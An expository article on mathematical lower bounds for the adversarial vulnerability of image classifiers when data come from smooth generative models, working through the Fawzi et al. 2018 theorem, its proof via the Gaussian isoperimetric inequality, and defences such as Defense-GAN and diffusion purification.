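# Adversarial vulnerability bounds for data drawn from smooth generative models

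## Classifiers, generators and the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality

A classifier is a function that gives each input, such as a photograph, one label from a fixed list. An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberately chosen change to an input that makes the classifier switch labels. Since 2018, several groups have proved upper limits on how well any classifier can resist such changes, each under some assumption about the data. Some of these limits assume that the data come from a smooth function applied to Gaussian noise, which is how many image generators work. Under this assumption, Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi proved in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) that if none of a classifier's classes dominates the data, many data points must lie close to a decision boundary. How close depends on how strongly the function can stretch the noise. The proof uses the Gaussian isoperimetric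 inequality, a theorem about Gaussian probability from the 1970s.

### Adversarial perturbations and decision regions

The best-known example comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They altered a photograph of a panda to fool GoogLeNet, a neural network for recognising images. For every number in the image, they computed whether raising or lowering it would increase the network's error, then shifted it by 0.007 in that direction. This shift corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, so the two pictures look the same to a person. *Convolutional neural networks*, a review for radiologists that reprints the pictures, reports that the network classified the original as "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered version as "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

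Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect as the sum of many small contributions. Suppose a network's output were a weighted sum of its inputs. Shifting every input by the same amount, in the direction of its weight's sign, changes the sum by the size of the shift times the average magnitude of the weights times the number of inputs. With 100,000 inputs and an average magnitude of 0.01, a shift of 0.007 changes the sum by 7, although no single input has changed visibly.

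Training a network on attacked images reduces its vulnerability to attack but does not eliminate it. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports tests of classifiers from RobustBench, a public benchmark of models built to resist attack, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. When an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 4/255 of its range, one classifier's accuracy fell from 79.1% to 53.1%, and another's from 75.3% to 38.8%.

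The 2018 bound treats any classifier, whether a deep network or a lookup table, as a partition of the input space, and uses nothing about its internal workings. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, so it is a point in a 3,072-dimensional space. A classifier f with K labels divides this space into K regions, C₁ to C_K, where Cᵢ contains every point with label i. The regions meet at decision boundaries, and an adversarial perturbation is a short step across one of them.

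Whether a perturbation is short depends on how its length is measured. The panda perturbation has size 0.007 when measured by the largest change to any single number. For an image of 100,000 numbers, its Euclidean length would be 0.007 × √100,000, or about 2.2. Fawzi and colleagues allow any norm on the image space, as long as they use the same norm to measure the generator's smoothness.

### Generators and the push-forward distribution

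A generator g is a function that turns a latent vector z into a data point g(z). The latent vector consists of d independent draws from the Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and d is the latent dimension. Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, describe several well-known types of model this way, including generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn by trying to fool a second network, and variational autoencoders (VAEs), which learn to compress data and rebuild it.

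The distribution of g(z) is called the push-forward distribution. The probability of a set of images is the Gaussian probability of all the latent vectors that g maps into it. Any partition of the images therefore induces a partition of the latent space, and each class has the same probability in both spaces. This allows a theorem about Gaussian vectors to be applied to images.

Fawzi and colleagues illustrate the set-up with the generator g(z) = (cos 2πz, sin 2πz), which has a single latent number z and winds the number line around the unit circle once per unit of z. Suppose a classifier labels points "up" if their second coordinate is positive and "down" otherwise. The upper half of the circle comes from the latent intervals (0, ½), (1, 1½), (−1, −½) and so on. Replacing z by −z swaps the two halves and leaves the Gaussian distribution of z unchanged, so each label has probability ½.

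### Lipschitz constant and modulus of continuity

The Lipschitz constant L of a generator g is the smallest number such that moving z by a distance t never moves g(z) by more than Lt. The circle generator has L = 2π, or about 6.28, so a latent step of 0.1 can move its output by at most 0.628. The actual straight-line distance is 0.618.

Neural networks usually have a finite Lipschitz constant because, as Salmona and colleagues note, their activation functions generally have one. The constant can still be large in a deep network, because the constants of successive layers multiply in the worst case. Two layers with constants 2 and 3, for example, can together stretch a distance sixfold. A Lipschitz generator is also continuous, so its outputs form one connected set even when the real data lie in separate pieces, as Issenhuth, Tanielian and colleagues (2022) point out in *Unveiling the Latent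 Space Geometry of Push-Forward Generative Models*.

Fawzi and colleagues use a looser condition that allows such pieces. A modulus of continuity ω is a function such that moving z by t never moves g(z) by more than ω(t). For a Lipschitz generator, ω(t) = Lt. If instead ω(t) = 0.5 + 3t, a latent step of 0.1 may move the output by up to 0.8, and even a vanishingly small step may move it by 0.5. The function ω must be increasing and invertible because the proof uses its inverse. A latent step of ω⁻¹(η) keeps the output within a distance η of where it started, and for a Lipschitz generator that step is η/L.

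### In-distribution and unconstrained robustness

A data point's in-distribution robustness is its distance to the nearest generator output that the classifier labels differently. Its unconstrained robustness is its distance to the nearest differently labeled point, whether or not the generator can produce that point.

The topmost point of the circle, (0, 1), is √2, or about 1.41, from the nearest generator outputs labelled "down", which are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). An attacker who may leave the circle can move straight down to its centre, which is also labelled "down" and is only 1 away.

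The unconstrained distance is at most the in-distribution distance, because every generator output is also a point of the space. Any upper bound on in-distribution robustness is therefore also an upper bound on unconstrained robustness. Attacks such as the one on the panda are unconstrained, because the altered picture need not be one that a generator of natural images could produce.

### Prediction-change and error-region risk

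Both distances compare the classifier's labels at different points and ignore the true label, which matters when a short distance is called a vulnerability. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) distinguishes the possible meanings of that term. Here c(x) is the true label of x, f(x) is the classifier's label, and an attacker can move x to any point x′ within a distance r.

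- Prediction-change risk is the probability that some x′ within reach has f(x′) ≠ f(x).
- Error-region risk is the probability that some x′ within reach has f(x′) ≠ c(x′).

A perfect classifier has an error-region risk of zero for every r, because there is no wrongly labelled point to reach. Its prediction-change risk can be as high as 1. For example, suppose the input is one random bit, the true label is that bit, and the classifier outputs that bit. An attacker who can flip the bit always changes the output, but the new output is still correct. The results of Diochnos and colleagues give an intermediate case with three random bits and a true label of 1 only for the string 111. One flip can change the label of 111 and of the three strings with a single zero. These are four of the eight strings, so the perfect classifier has a prediction-change risk of 0.5.

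The two risks can also differ in the other direction. A classifier that labels every photograph "cat" has no prediction-change risk, but it misclassifies every photograph of a dog.

Diochnos and colleagues show that the definitions coincide when the classifier labels the original inputs correctly and no allowed perturbation changes their true label. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models*, mention only the condition on the true label. That is not quite enough, because the condition can hold while a classifier that always answers "cat" mislabels some of the original inputs.

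Researchers disagree about which risk to study. Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error region because only it guarantees that the attacked input is misclassified. In *Robust in Practice*, a paper on quantum classifiers, Liao, Convy and colleagues (2021) prefer prediction change for practical tasks. They argue that the error region requires a true label for every point in the space, but a photograph with arbitrary noise added may no longer correspond to any real scene, and so may have no true label.

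Fawzi and colleagues measure the distance to a change in prediction, so the share of data points whose unconstrained robustness is at most η is exactly the prediction-change risk at distance η. Their bound therefore applies to perfect classifiers too, and a short distance to the boundary is a defect only where the true label stays the same over that distance. It is easy to accept that the label stays the same when the change is imperceptible, but much harder when the change amounts to a large fraction of the image.

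### The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality

Among all bodies of a given volume in ordinary space, the ball has the least surface area and gains the least volume from adding a layer of fixed thickness all around. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality is the analogous result with Gaussian probability in place of volume. In this case the best shape is a half-space, the set of all points on one side of a flat boundary.

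Write Φ(a) for the probability that a single standard Gaussian number is at most a, so that Φ(0) = 0.5. Let A be a set of latent vectors with probability Φ(a), and let A_t be the enlarged set of all points within a distance t of A. Then

P(A_t) ≥ Φ(a + t),

with equality when A is a half-space. C. Borell proved this in the 1970s, and V. N. Sudakov and B. S. Tsirelson did so independently, as Latała, in *On Some Inequalities for Gaussian Measures*, recounts. One route to it starts from a sphere in very many dimensions. A few coordinates of a random point on such a sphere, suitably scaled, behave almost like independent Gaussian numbers, and the round caps that grow least on the sphere turn into half-spaces. *Isoperimetric and stable sets for log-concave perturbations of Gaussian measures* (2014) describes this limit, and adds that half-spaces are the only optimal sets, apart from differences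 of zero volume. Later mathematicians found quite different proofs; *Robust dimension free isoperimetry in Gaussian space* (2012) lists several, including one by Bobkov that begins with an inequality on the corners of a cube.

For example, let A be the half-space where the first latent coordinate is at most 0. It has probability 0.5, so a = 0. Enlarging A by t = 2 gives the half-space where the first coordinate is at most 2, which has probability Φ(2), or about 0.977, so about 2.3% of latent vectors lie further than 2 from A.

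Other sets of probability 0.5 gain at least as much probability as a half-space when enlarged by the same margin. In one dimension, the interval from −0.674 to 0.674 has probability 0.5, and enlarging it by 2 on each side raises this to about 0.993. Enlarging the scattered intervals that map to the upper half of the circle by just 0.25 covers the whole line, while the same margin raises the probability of a half-line from 0.5 to only Φ(0.25), or about 0.60. Splitting a class into many pieces gives it more boundary, so more points lie near the boundary.

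Small sets also grow quickly. For a set of probability 0.01, a is about −2.33, and enlarging the set by 2 raises its probability to at least Φ(−0.33), roughly 0.37.

None of these figures depends on d. Whether a point lies within 2 of the half-space depends only on its first coordinate, because the other coordinates run parallel to the boundary. The first coordinate is a standard Gaussian for every d. For sets of any other shape, the inequality guarantees at least the same growth in every dimension.

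The length of the vector, however, does depend on d. Its square is a sum of d squares that each average 1, and Fawzi and colleagues place the mean length between √(d − 1) and √d. That is about 10 for d = 100 and about 100 for d = 10,000. A step of 2 is a fifth of a typical vector's length when d = 100 and a fiftieth when d = 10,000, but in both cases the half-space enlarged by that step contains 97.7% of the probability.

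The inequality also shows that the length of a latent vector varies little. Take the ball that contains the shorter half of all latent vectors. Increasing its radius by 2 gives a ball that contains at least 97.7% of them. The same argument applied to the longer half shows that at least 95.4% of latent vectors have a length within 2 of the median, a corollary that Latała states in more general form. In 10,000 dimensions, nearly all latent vectors lie in a thin shell about 100 from the origin, and at least 97.7% of them lie within 2 of any set that has half the probability. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure. A generator with Lipschitz constant L maps a latent step of 2 to a change of at most 2L in the data.

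## The 2018 bound for any classifier

Fawzi and colleagues published their theorem at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2018. It sets a minimum for the share of data points within distance η of a decision boundary.

### The theorem

Let f be a classifier with K labels, and let P(Cᵢ) be the probability that f gives label i to a random generator output. Write Φ⁻¹(p) for the number at which Φ reaches p, so that Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. For each label i, define

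aᵢ = Φ⁻¹(1 − P(Cᵢ)),

so that Φ(aᵢ) is the probability of all the other labels together. Suppose the generator has an increasing, invertible modulus of continuity ω, and let r be the in-distribution robustness of a random data point. Then

P(r ≤ η) ≥ Σᵢ [Φ(aᵢ + ω⁻¹(η)) − Φ(aᵢ)],

where the sum runs over the K labels.

The right-hand side depends on the classifier only through how often it assigns each label, and on the generator only through ω. The classifier's accuracy, the number of pixels and the latent dimension do not appear in it.

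### The proof

The proof is easiest to follow with an example, here a classifier with ten equally likely labels and a latent step t of 0.158.

Each class Cᵢ corresponds to a set Bᵢ in latent space, which contains the latent vectors z for which f(g(z)) = i. Bᵢ has the same probability as Cᵢ, 0.1 in the example. It can have any shape and may consist of many separate pieces.

For label 3, for example, let A be the complement of B₃, the set of latent vectors that lead to any of the other nine labels. A has probability 0.9, so a₃ is about 1.28. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, enlarging A by t gives a set with probability at least Φ(a₃ + t), which is Φ(1.44), or 0.925.

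The enlarged set consists of A and a strip just inside the edge of B₃, containing the vectors of B₃ within t of A. Subtracting the probability of A leaves at least 0.025 for the strip. Since B₃ has probability 0.1, at least a quarter of its probability lies in the strip.

The same argument gives a strip for every other label. The ten strips lie inside ten sets that do not overlap, so their probabilities add up to at least 0.25. The argument enlarges the complement of each class to keep the strips from overlapping. If it enlarged the classes instead, the strips would lie outside them, and a point near a corner where several classes meet would count more than once.

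The last step uses g to move from latent vectors to generator outputs. Every vector z in a strip has a vector z′ within distance t that leads to a different label. By the definition of ω, g(z) and g(z′) are at most ω(t) apart, and choosing t = ω⁻¹(η) makes this distance at most η. Since g(z′) is a generator output with a different label from g(z), the in-distribution robustness of g(z) is at most η, which completes the proof.

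With ten equal classes and a generator of Lipschitz constant L, at least a quarter of the data points lie within 0.158L of an output with a different label. If ω(t) = 0.5 + 3t instead, the distance is 0.5 + 3 × 0.158, or 0.974. The theorem gives no bound for distances below 0.5 for this ω, because ω⁻¹ is undefined there.

Only the last step uses the smoothness of the generator. Fawzi and colleagues point out that measuring distances in latent space replaces ω with the identity function and removes the need for a smoothness assumption. Even for a very rough generator, a quarter of latent vectors lie within 0.158 of a vector whose output gets a different label, and half lie within 0.363. When d = 100, a typical latent vector has length 10, so these distances are 1.6% and 3.6% of its length.

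### Simplified forms

The exact bound requires Φ⁻¹, so Fawzi and colleagues also give two simpler forms. The first, the balanced form, applies when no label has a probability above ½:

P(r ≤ η) ≥ 1 − √(π/2) · exp(−ω⁻¹(η)²/2).

The factor √(π/2) is about 1.25, so the right-hand side is negative when ω⁻¹(η) is below √(ln(π/2)), or about 0.67. Below that distance the balanced form gives no information. The exact form is positive at every positive latent distance if the classifier uses at least two labels.

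The factor √(π/2) comes from the way the proof estimates the tail of the Gaussian distribution, and a change of variable removes it. The quantity 1 − Φ(a + t) is the integral of the Gaussian density from a + t upwards. Shifting the variable by t turns this into an integral from a upwards, in which the density at u is multiplied by exp(−ut − t²/2). When a is at least 0, this multiplier is at most exp(−at − t²/2), and so

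1 − Φ(a + t) ≤ [1 − Φ(a)] · exp(−at − t²/2).

If no label has a probability above ½, every aᵢ is at least 0. Dropping the term −at and summing over the labels gives P(r ≤ η) ≥ 1 − exp(−ω⁻¹(η)²/2). This lower bound is positive whenever the latent distance ω⁻¹(η) is positive.

The second simplified form is for K equally likely labels, with K at least 5. It reads

P(r ≤ η) ≥ 1 − √(π/2) · exp(−ω⁻¹(η)²/2) · exp(−ω⁻¹(η) · √(ln(K²/(4π ln K)))).

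The condition on K is there because the quantity under the last square root would be negative for two, three or four classes.

In the published paper, the last exponent contains η where the formula above has ω⁻¹(η). This appears to be a slip, because the appendix derives the formula from an inequality for Φ(a + t) that has the same step t in both exponents, and t = ω⁻¹(η) in the theorem. The February 2018 preprint, which states the theorem for latent distances, also has the same quantity in both exponents.

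The difference matters when the generator stretches distances. For example, g(z) = 10z has a Lipschitz constant of 10. If the latent space is cut into ten equally likely slabs according to the first coordinate, the two outermost slabs begin at 1.28 and −1.28. The 2.3% of latent vectors whose first coordinate is above 2.28 or below −2.28 are more than 1 from any boundary, so their outputs are more than 10 from any boundary. For η = 10, the published formula implies that at most about 0.001% of the data can be that far from a boundary. The corrected formula gives a limit of 25%, which is consistent with the example.

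The table gives the minimum share of data points near a boundary according to each form. A dash means the form gives no information at that distance.

| Latent distance ω⁻¹(η) | Exact form, K = 2 | Exact form, K = 10 | Balanced form | Corrected equal-class form, K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.158 | 12.6% | 25% | – | – |
| 0.363 | 28.3% | 50% | – | 21.7% |
| 0.5 | 38.3% | 62.6% | – | 36.6% |
| 1 | 68.3% | 88.7% | 24.0% | 75.0% |
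| 2 | 95.4% | 99.5% | 83.0% | 98.2% |

The simplified forms are adequate for large distances, but the exact form is much better for the distances relevant to the most vulnerable quarter or half of the data.

### The number and balance of classes

With two equally likely classes, a quarter of latent vectors lie within 0.319 of a boundary and half lie within 0.674. These distances are about twice those for ten classes. Increasing the number of classes beyond ten has less effect. The distance that covers half the vectors is 0.250 for 100 classes and 0.200 for 1,000.

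More classes should mean less robustness. Merging two labels removes the boundary between them and adds no new one, so no point moves closer to a boundary. Splitting a label has the opposite effect. Fawzi and colleagues note that experiments also find lower robustness with more classes, whereas an earlier theoretical bound had suggested the opposite.

The exact form also limits the average latent distance to a boundary. Integrating the largest possible share of points beyond each distance shows that this average is at most the sum over labels of φ(aᵢ) − aᵢP(Cᵢ), where φ is the Gaussian density. The limit is about 0.80 for two equal classes and about 0.47 for ten, which the preprint rounds up to 0.48.

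The bound is also weaker when the classifier uses some labels more often than others. For two labels with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the exact form puts at least 38% of points within a latent distance of 1, compared with 68% for two equally likely labels. For probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 the figure falls to 9%, and it is 0 for a classifier that always gives the same answer. These probabilities describe how often the classifier uses each label, which may differ from how often each class occurs. An accurate classifier for balanced data must use its labels about equally often, so only a less accurate one can avoid the bound this way.

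*Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which dropping a label makes a classifier more accurate under attack. The data come from three overlapping Gaussian distributions in a row, with shares of 35%, 30% and 35%. The classifier with the fewest errors on unperturbed data gives the middle class its own interval. When an attacker can move the points, a classifier that never uses the middle label makes fewer errors in total, although it misclassifies every point in the middle class.

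### How tight the bound is

For two classes, the bound cannot be improved without further assumptions. Suppose the classifier's label depends only on whether the first latent coordinate is positive, and a latent step of length t moves the output by exactly ω(t), as it does for the generator g(z) = Lz. A data point then lies within η of a differently labelled output when its first latent coordinate is within ω⁻¹(η) of 0. This has probability 2Φ(ω⁻¹(η)) − 1, which equals the theorem's bound for two equal classes. Moving the boundary away from 0 gives an example that attains the bound for two unequal classes.

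If some latent steps move the output by less than ω(t), more data points may lie within η of a boundary than the theorem requires. For the circle generator from the previous section, with L = 2π, a distance of √2 corresponds to a latent step of 0.225. The theorem then guarantees that at least 18% of points lie within √2 of a boundary, but all of them do. The bound is loose partly because the straight-line distance between two points on the circle is shorter than the arc, but mainly because each label corresponds to many separate latent intervals.

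Fawzi and colleagues conclude that classifiers are most robust when their decision boundaries are flat in latent space. Such a boundary can still be strongly curved in image space, because the generator g can be nonlinear. A classifier may therefore need to be a complicated function of the pixels to have a flat boundary in latent space.

A near-converse also holds. *Robust dimension free isoperimetry in Gaussian space* shows that a set whose boundary is almost as small as that of a half-space must itself be close to a half-space, with an estimate that does not weaken as the dimension grows. A two-class classifier that almost attains the bound at small distances must therefore divide the latent space almost like a half-space. Dobriban and colleagues used results of this kind to study two classes that are themselves Gaussian, and showed that in certain cases every nearly optimal robust classifier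 is close to linear.

#### Three or more classes

The bound is also an equality when the classifier's regions are linearly separable in latent space, but only if there are two classes. Fawzi and colleagues state the equality without this restriction. The theorem applies the isoperimetric inequality to the complement of each class, so equality requires every complement to be a half-space. Every class would then be a half-space too, but at least two of any three half-spaces overlap.

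For more than two classes, Milman and Neeman (2018) proved in *The Gaussian Multi-Bubble Conjecture* that the partition with the smallest Gaussian-weighted boundary is a simplicial cluster, as long as there are at most d + 1 classes. A simplicial cluster with K equal classes can be constructed by placing K points at equal distances from one another around the origin and assigning each latent vector to the nearest point. For three classes, the boundary consists of three flat pieces that meet at angles of 120°, like the arms of a Y. The limit is d + 1 because d-dimensional space has room for only d + 1 equidistant points. The survey *Multi-Bubble Isoperimetric Problems* (2025) confirms that the theorem covers the whole range to which the conjecture applies. A classifier with 1,000 labels and a generator with d = 100 fall outside this range, but the 2018 bound still holds for them.

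This result lets us calculate how loose the 2018 bound is at small distances. In a simplicial cluster with K equal classes, the label is the position of the largest of K independent Gaussian numbers. Integrating over the class boundaries shows that the share of vectors within a small distance t of a boundary is about √2 · M · t, where M is the average value of the largest number. For ten classes, M is 1.54, so the share is about 2.18t, while the exact form of the bound gives about 1.76t. Even the best ten-class partition has 24% more points near its boundaries than the bound requires. The excess is 10% for three classes and grows with the number of classes, but the ratio of the actual share to the bound always stays below √2. The 2018 bound is thus close to the best possible for small latent distances, even with many classes.

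Issenhuth and colleagues studied the same strips along the boundaries for a different purpose. When a continuous generator covers separate clusters of real data, some of its outputs fall between them, and these come from latent vectors near the boundaries. In one experiment they trained a GAN with three latent dimensions on three classes of handwritten digits, then marked the latent vectors whose images a separate classifier labelled with low confidence. The marked vectors formed a pattern close to the three-armed optimum. In this small case, training had arranged the classes in nearly the best way for robustness, although it was not explicitly designed to do so.

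#### A checkerboard

Some partitions are far less robust than the bound requires. Fawzi and colleagues give the example of a d-dimensional checkerboard, which divides the latent space into cubes of side 1 in two colours, so that any two cubes that share a face have different colours. Each colour has probability ½.

To change colour, it is enough to move a single coordinate past the nearest whole number. A vector is therefore further than t from the other colour only if every one of its d coordinates is further than t from a whole number. For t up to ½, the probability of this is at most (1 − t)ᵈ, so the share of vectors within t of a boundary is at least

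1 − (1 − t)ᵈ.

With d = 100, at least 99.4% of vectors in the checkerboard lie within 0.05 of the other colour, compared with 4% for a half-space with the same probability. Half of the vectors in the checkerboard lie within 0.007 of a boundary, about a hundredth of the corresponding distance for a half-space.

The checkerboard becomes less robust as d increases, while the half-space remains equally robust. The theorem has no term in d because it must hold for the most robust partition.

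### Where the dimension enters

Fawzi and colleagues conclude that classifiers are vulnerable to very small perturbations when the latent dimension d is high. The theorem itself does not contain d, but they use d to judge whether a perturbation is small.

Suppose that the generator has Lipschitz constant L and that no label has a probability above ½. By the balanced form of the bound, at least 83% of data points lie within 2L of a differently labelled output. To judge whether 2L is small, Fawzi and colleagues compare it with the data points' average distance from the origin. They rescale the data so that this average equals the average length of a latent vector, which is between √(d − 1) and √d. A perturbation of length 2L is then at most 2L/√(d − 1) times this average. If L = 1, that is 20% for d = 100 and 2% for d = 10,000. If L = 10, it is 200% and 20%, so the perturbation is small only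 if L is much smaller than √d.

The version submitted to the conference was less clear about this. An anonymous reviewer of Fawzi and colleagues' paper called its conclusions about dimension "unclear or possibly incorrect". The draft assumed that the length of an image grows like √d, and the reviewer saw no reason why it should if d is the dimension of the latent space. The draft also assumed that L stays constant, but the reviewer objected that L changes when the generated images are merely enlarged. The further assumption that the data are normalised would keep the length of an image constant, so the assumptions seemed incompatible to the reviewer.

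If each pixel of a 32 × 32 image is replaced with a 2 × 2 block of identical pixels, every squared pixel difference between two images occurs four times. All Euclidean distances therefore double, and so does L. The pictures look the same, and the classification task is no harder or easier.

The published version deals with this through the rescaling described above. A footnote adds that if the data have not been rescaled, the argument still works with a normalised Lipschitz constant,

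L′ = L · E‖z‖ / E‖g(z)‖,

where E‖z‖ is the average length of a latent vector and E‖g(z)‖ is the average length of a data point. Enlarging the images doubles both L and E‖g(z)‖, so L′ does not change. This answers the reviewer's example. It also explains why the length of an image may be set to about √d, since this is just a choice of units.

The same correction helps with a problem that Fawzi and colleagues mention in their preprint. Suppose a generator with d = 100 is given another 9,900 latent coordinates that have no effect on its output. The length of a typical latent vector rises from 10 to 100, so a latent distance of 0.158 falls from 1.6% of that length to 0.16%, although the images and the classifier are the same. The preprint excludes such generators by assumption. The normalised constant makes this exclusion unnecessary for distances between images, because L′ and √d both increase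 tenfold and L′/√d stays the same.

The dimension d cancels out of the comparison. A latent step of size t changes a data point by at most tL, which is a fraction tL/E‖g(z)‖ of the average length of a data point. Requiring L′ to be much smaller than √d is therefore the same as requiring L to be much smaller than that average length. The footnote makes the argument consistent, but it does not show that generators with larger latent spaces meet this condition. That depends on how L′ changes as d grows, which the theorem does not specify.

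Comparing perturbations with the length of a data point has another drawback. Adding the same constant to every pixel of every image changes E‖g(z)‖ but not the distances between images, so L′ depends on which pixel value counts as zero. The average distance D between two independently generated images does not have this problem, and it reveals what a large latent dimension really contributes. Two independent latent vectors are on average at most √(2d) apart, so their images are on average at most L√(2d) apart. It follows that

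L ≥ D/√(2d).

For d = 100, L is at least 7% of D. With ten equal classes, the distance within which the theorem places a quarter of the data, 0.158L, is therefore at least 1.1% of D, and the distance for half of the data is at least 2.6% of D. With d = 10,000, both minimums are ten times smaller. The theorem can therefore imply very small perturbations when the latent dimension is large, but only if L is close to its minimum. A generator that stretches some latent directions much more than others can have an L far above the minimum. In Fawzi and colleagues' experiment on photographs of house numbers, the resulting limit in image space was about ten times the distances they measured.

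## Perturbations off the data, shared perturbations and imperfect generators

The 2018 bound limits how far a data point can be from a differently labelled generator output. Attackers can also use images that the generator cannot produce, and they often design an attack on one classifier and use it against another. No known generator reproduces natural images exactly. Fawzi and colleagues proved a further theorem for each of these three complications.

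### Labelling by the nearest generator output

The 2018 bound limits both in-distribution and unconstrained robustness. For some classifiers, the unconstrained distance is much smaller than the in-distribution distance, which suggests that a stricter bound on unconstrained robustness might exist. Fawzi and colleagues show that, for any given generator, such a bound could be at most twice as strict.

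Any classifier f can be turned into a second classifier, f̃, which gives an image x the label that f gives to the generator output closest to x. The two classifiers may differ elsewhere, but they agree on every generator output, so they have the same accuracy on generated data and the same in-distribution robustness. By the theorem, the unconstrained robustness of f̃ at every generator output is at least half its in-distribution robustness there.

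The proof uses only the triangle inequality. Suppose an attacker changes the label by moving a generator output x to some point x′, and let y be the generator output closest to x′. Since x is also a generator output, y is no further from x′ than x is, so the distance from x to y is at most twice the length of the attacker's step. But f̃ gives y the same label as x′, which differs from the label of x, so the distance from x to y is at least the in-distribution robustness of x. The attacker's step is therefore at least half the in-distribution robustness of x.

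The factor of two can occur with the circle generator. Suppose f labels a point of the circle "down" only if it lies within 10° of the lowest point, and "up" otherwise. The topmost point is then 1.99 from the nearest output labelled "down". Under f̃, the "down" region is a wedge with its tip at the centre of the circle, so a step of just over 1 from the topmost point reaches it.

Any bound on unconstrained robustness that holds for every classifier also implies a bound on in-distribution robustness at twice the distance. Suppose someone proved that, for a certain generator, every classifier has half of its data within a distance B of a differently labelled point, which need not be a generator output. This bound would apply to f̃, so by the theorem, half of the data would lie within 2B of a differently labelled generator output under f̃, and therefore under f.

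A bound that uses only the Lipschitz constant and the label frequencies cannot improve on the 2018 bound, even by the factor of two. For the generator g(z) = Lz, every point of the space is a generator output, so the two kinds of robustness are equal, and the two-class example from the previous section attains the 2018 bound for both.

The theorem guarantees nothing about f itself, and an ordinary neural network can have a much larger gap between the two distances. Fawzi and colleagues also note that f̃ may be more complicated than f. For instance, f̃ is generally nonlinear when f is linear.

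Real images are rarely exact generator outputs. *The Robust Manifold Defense* (Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues, 2017) extends the triangle inequality argument to this case. If a real image lies within s of its nearest generator output and an attacker moves it by at most r, the nearest outputs before and after the attack are at most 2s + 2r apart. So f̃ keeps its label as long as r + s is less than half the in-distribution robustness of the first output. If s alone is more than half that robustness, there is no guarantee.

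### Defense-GAN and later purification methods

In *Defense-GAN*, Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018) turned nearest-output classification into a practical defence. They trained a GAN on unperturbed images. To classify a new image, they searched for the latent vector whose output was closest to that image and passed the output to an ordinary classifier. They searched by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the latent vector to reduce the distance. Because the search can get stuck at a poor solution, they ran 200 steps from each of ten random starting points.

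On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, an attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.3 of its range reduced one classifier's accuracy from 99.7% to 21.7%. Defense-GAN raised the accuracy under attack to 98.8%. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures, the accuracy of the same type of classifier fell from 93.4% to 10.2%, and Defense-GAN raised it to 87.9%.

These attacks relied on gradients, which are hard to compute through a long search. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reports an attack that avoids computing them by looking for misclassified images among the generator's own outputs. Such images exist, and an exact search would return them unchanged, so the classifier would mislabel them. Defense-GAN's inexact search returned different images instead, so the attack failed.

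The same paper describes another attack, which computes gradients by replacing the search with a simple approximation. According to Jalal and colleagues, this attack reduced Defense-GAN's accuracy on MNIST from a claimed 96% to 55%. They then reduced it to 3% without allowing larger perturbations. Their method looked for a generator output close to the original image that the classifier would mislabel even with random noise added. The noise imitated the errors of Defense-GAN's search, so the attack no longer depended on exactly where the search ended.

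The inexact search therefore made successful perturbations harder to find without eliminating them. An exact search would not have solved the problem, because the theorem guarantees only half the in-distribution robustness, and these classifiers mislabelled generator outputs close to the test images. Samangouei and colleagues had observed that accuracy under attack declined when the search ran for too many steps. They explained that a very close match to the attacked image also reproduces part of the perturbation.

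*Adversarially Robust Classification by Conditional Generative Model Inversion* (2022) proposes a method closer to the theorem. It uses a generator that takes a class as an additional input, and picks the class that can produce the image closest to the input image. This removes the separate classifier that made Defense-GAN vulnerable. If the search for that closest image is exact, the unconstrained robustness of a generated image is at least half its distance to the nearest output of another class, so the guarantee is weak when the generator's classes are close together.

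More recent defences use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps. The defence adds noise to the attacked image and lets the model remove it. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, found that this leaves images further from the originals than the attack did. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, attacks moved images by an average Euclidean distance of about 1.1. After purification, the images were between 2.8 and 3.6 from the originals, depending on the method. If the model can output the original image, the output nearest to the attacked image is at most twice the length of the attack from the original, which here is at most 2.3. These purifiers therefore do not find the nearest output, and the theorem does not apply to them.

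Liu and Wei also tested purification with the model's random noise held fixed. It shrank a neighbourhood of radius 1.00 around an image to a radius of 0.24. It mainly removed perturbations that point away from the set of natural images and left those along it largely intact. A classifier with low in-distribution robustness would therefore gain little from purification.

Estimates of how well these defences work have fallen as attacks have improved. Liu and Wei recount that a diffusion purifier's accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 was 70.64% in the first evaluation, 46.84% in a later one, and 16.8% in a third that removed the effect of randomness. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, Nguyen and Ta (2026), in *NADD*, report 44.23% against a standard set of attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 4/255 of its range, which they describe as a record.

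### Perturbations that fool two classifiers

An attacker who cannot inspect a classifier can train a substitute, compute perturbations for it and try them on the real target. In one of Samangouei and colleagues' tests, the attacker had only 150 digit images and the ability to query the target. Perturbations computed on the substitute still reduced the accuracy of an undefended target from 96.2% to 21.3%.

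Fawzi and colleagues prove that two similar classifiers must share some perturbations. Let f and h be classifiers that disagree on at most a share δ of generated data, and suppose that f gives no label with a probability above ½ − δ. For a random generator output x, the probability that some single perturbation of length at most η changes both f's label and h's label is at least

1 − √(π/2) · exp(−ω⁻¹(η)²/2) − 2δ.

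This is the balanced form of the 2018 bound, reduced by 2δ. For example, if each classifier mislabels at most 2.5% of the data, they disagree on at most 5%. At a latent distance of 2, the balanced form gives 83%, so at least 73% of data points have a shared perturbation.

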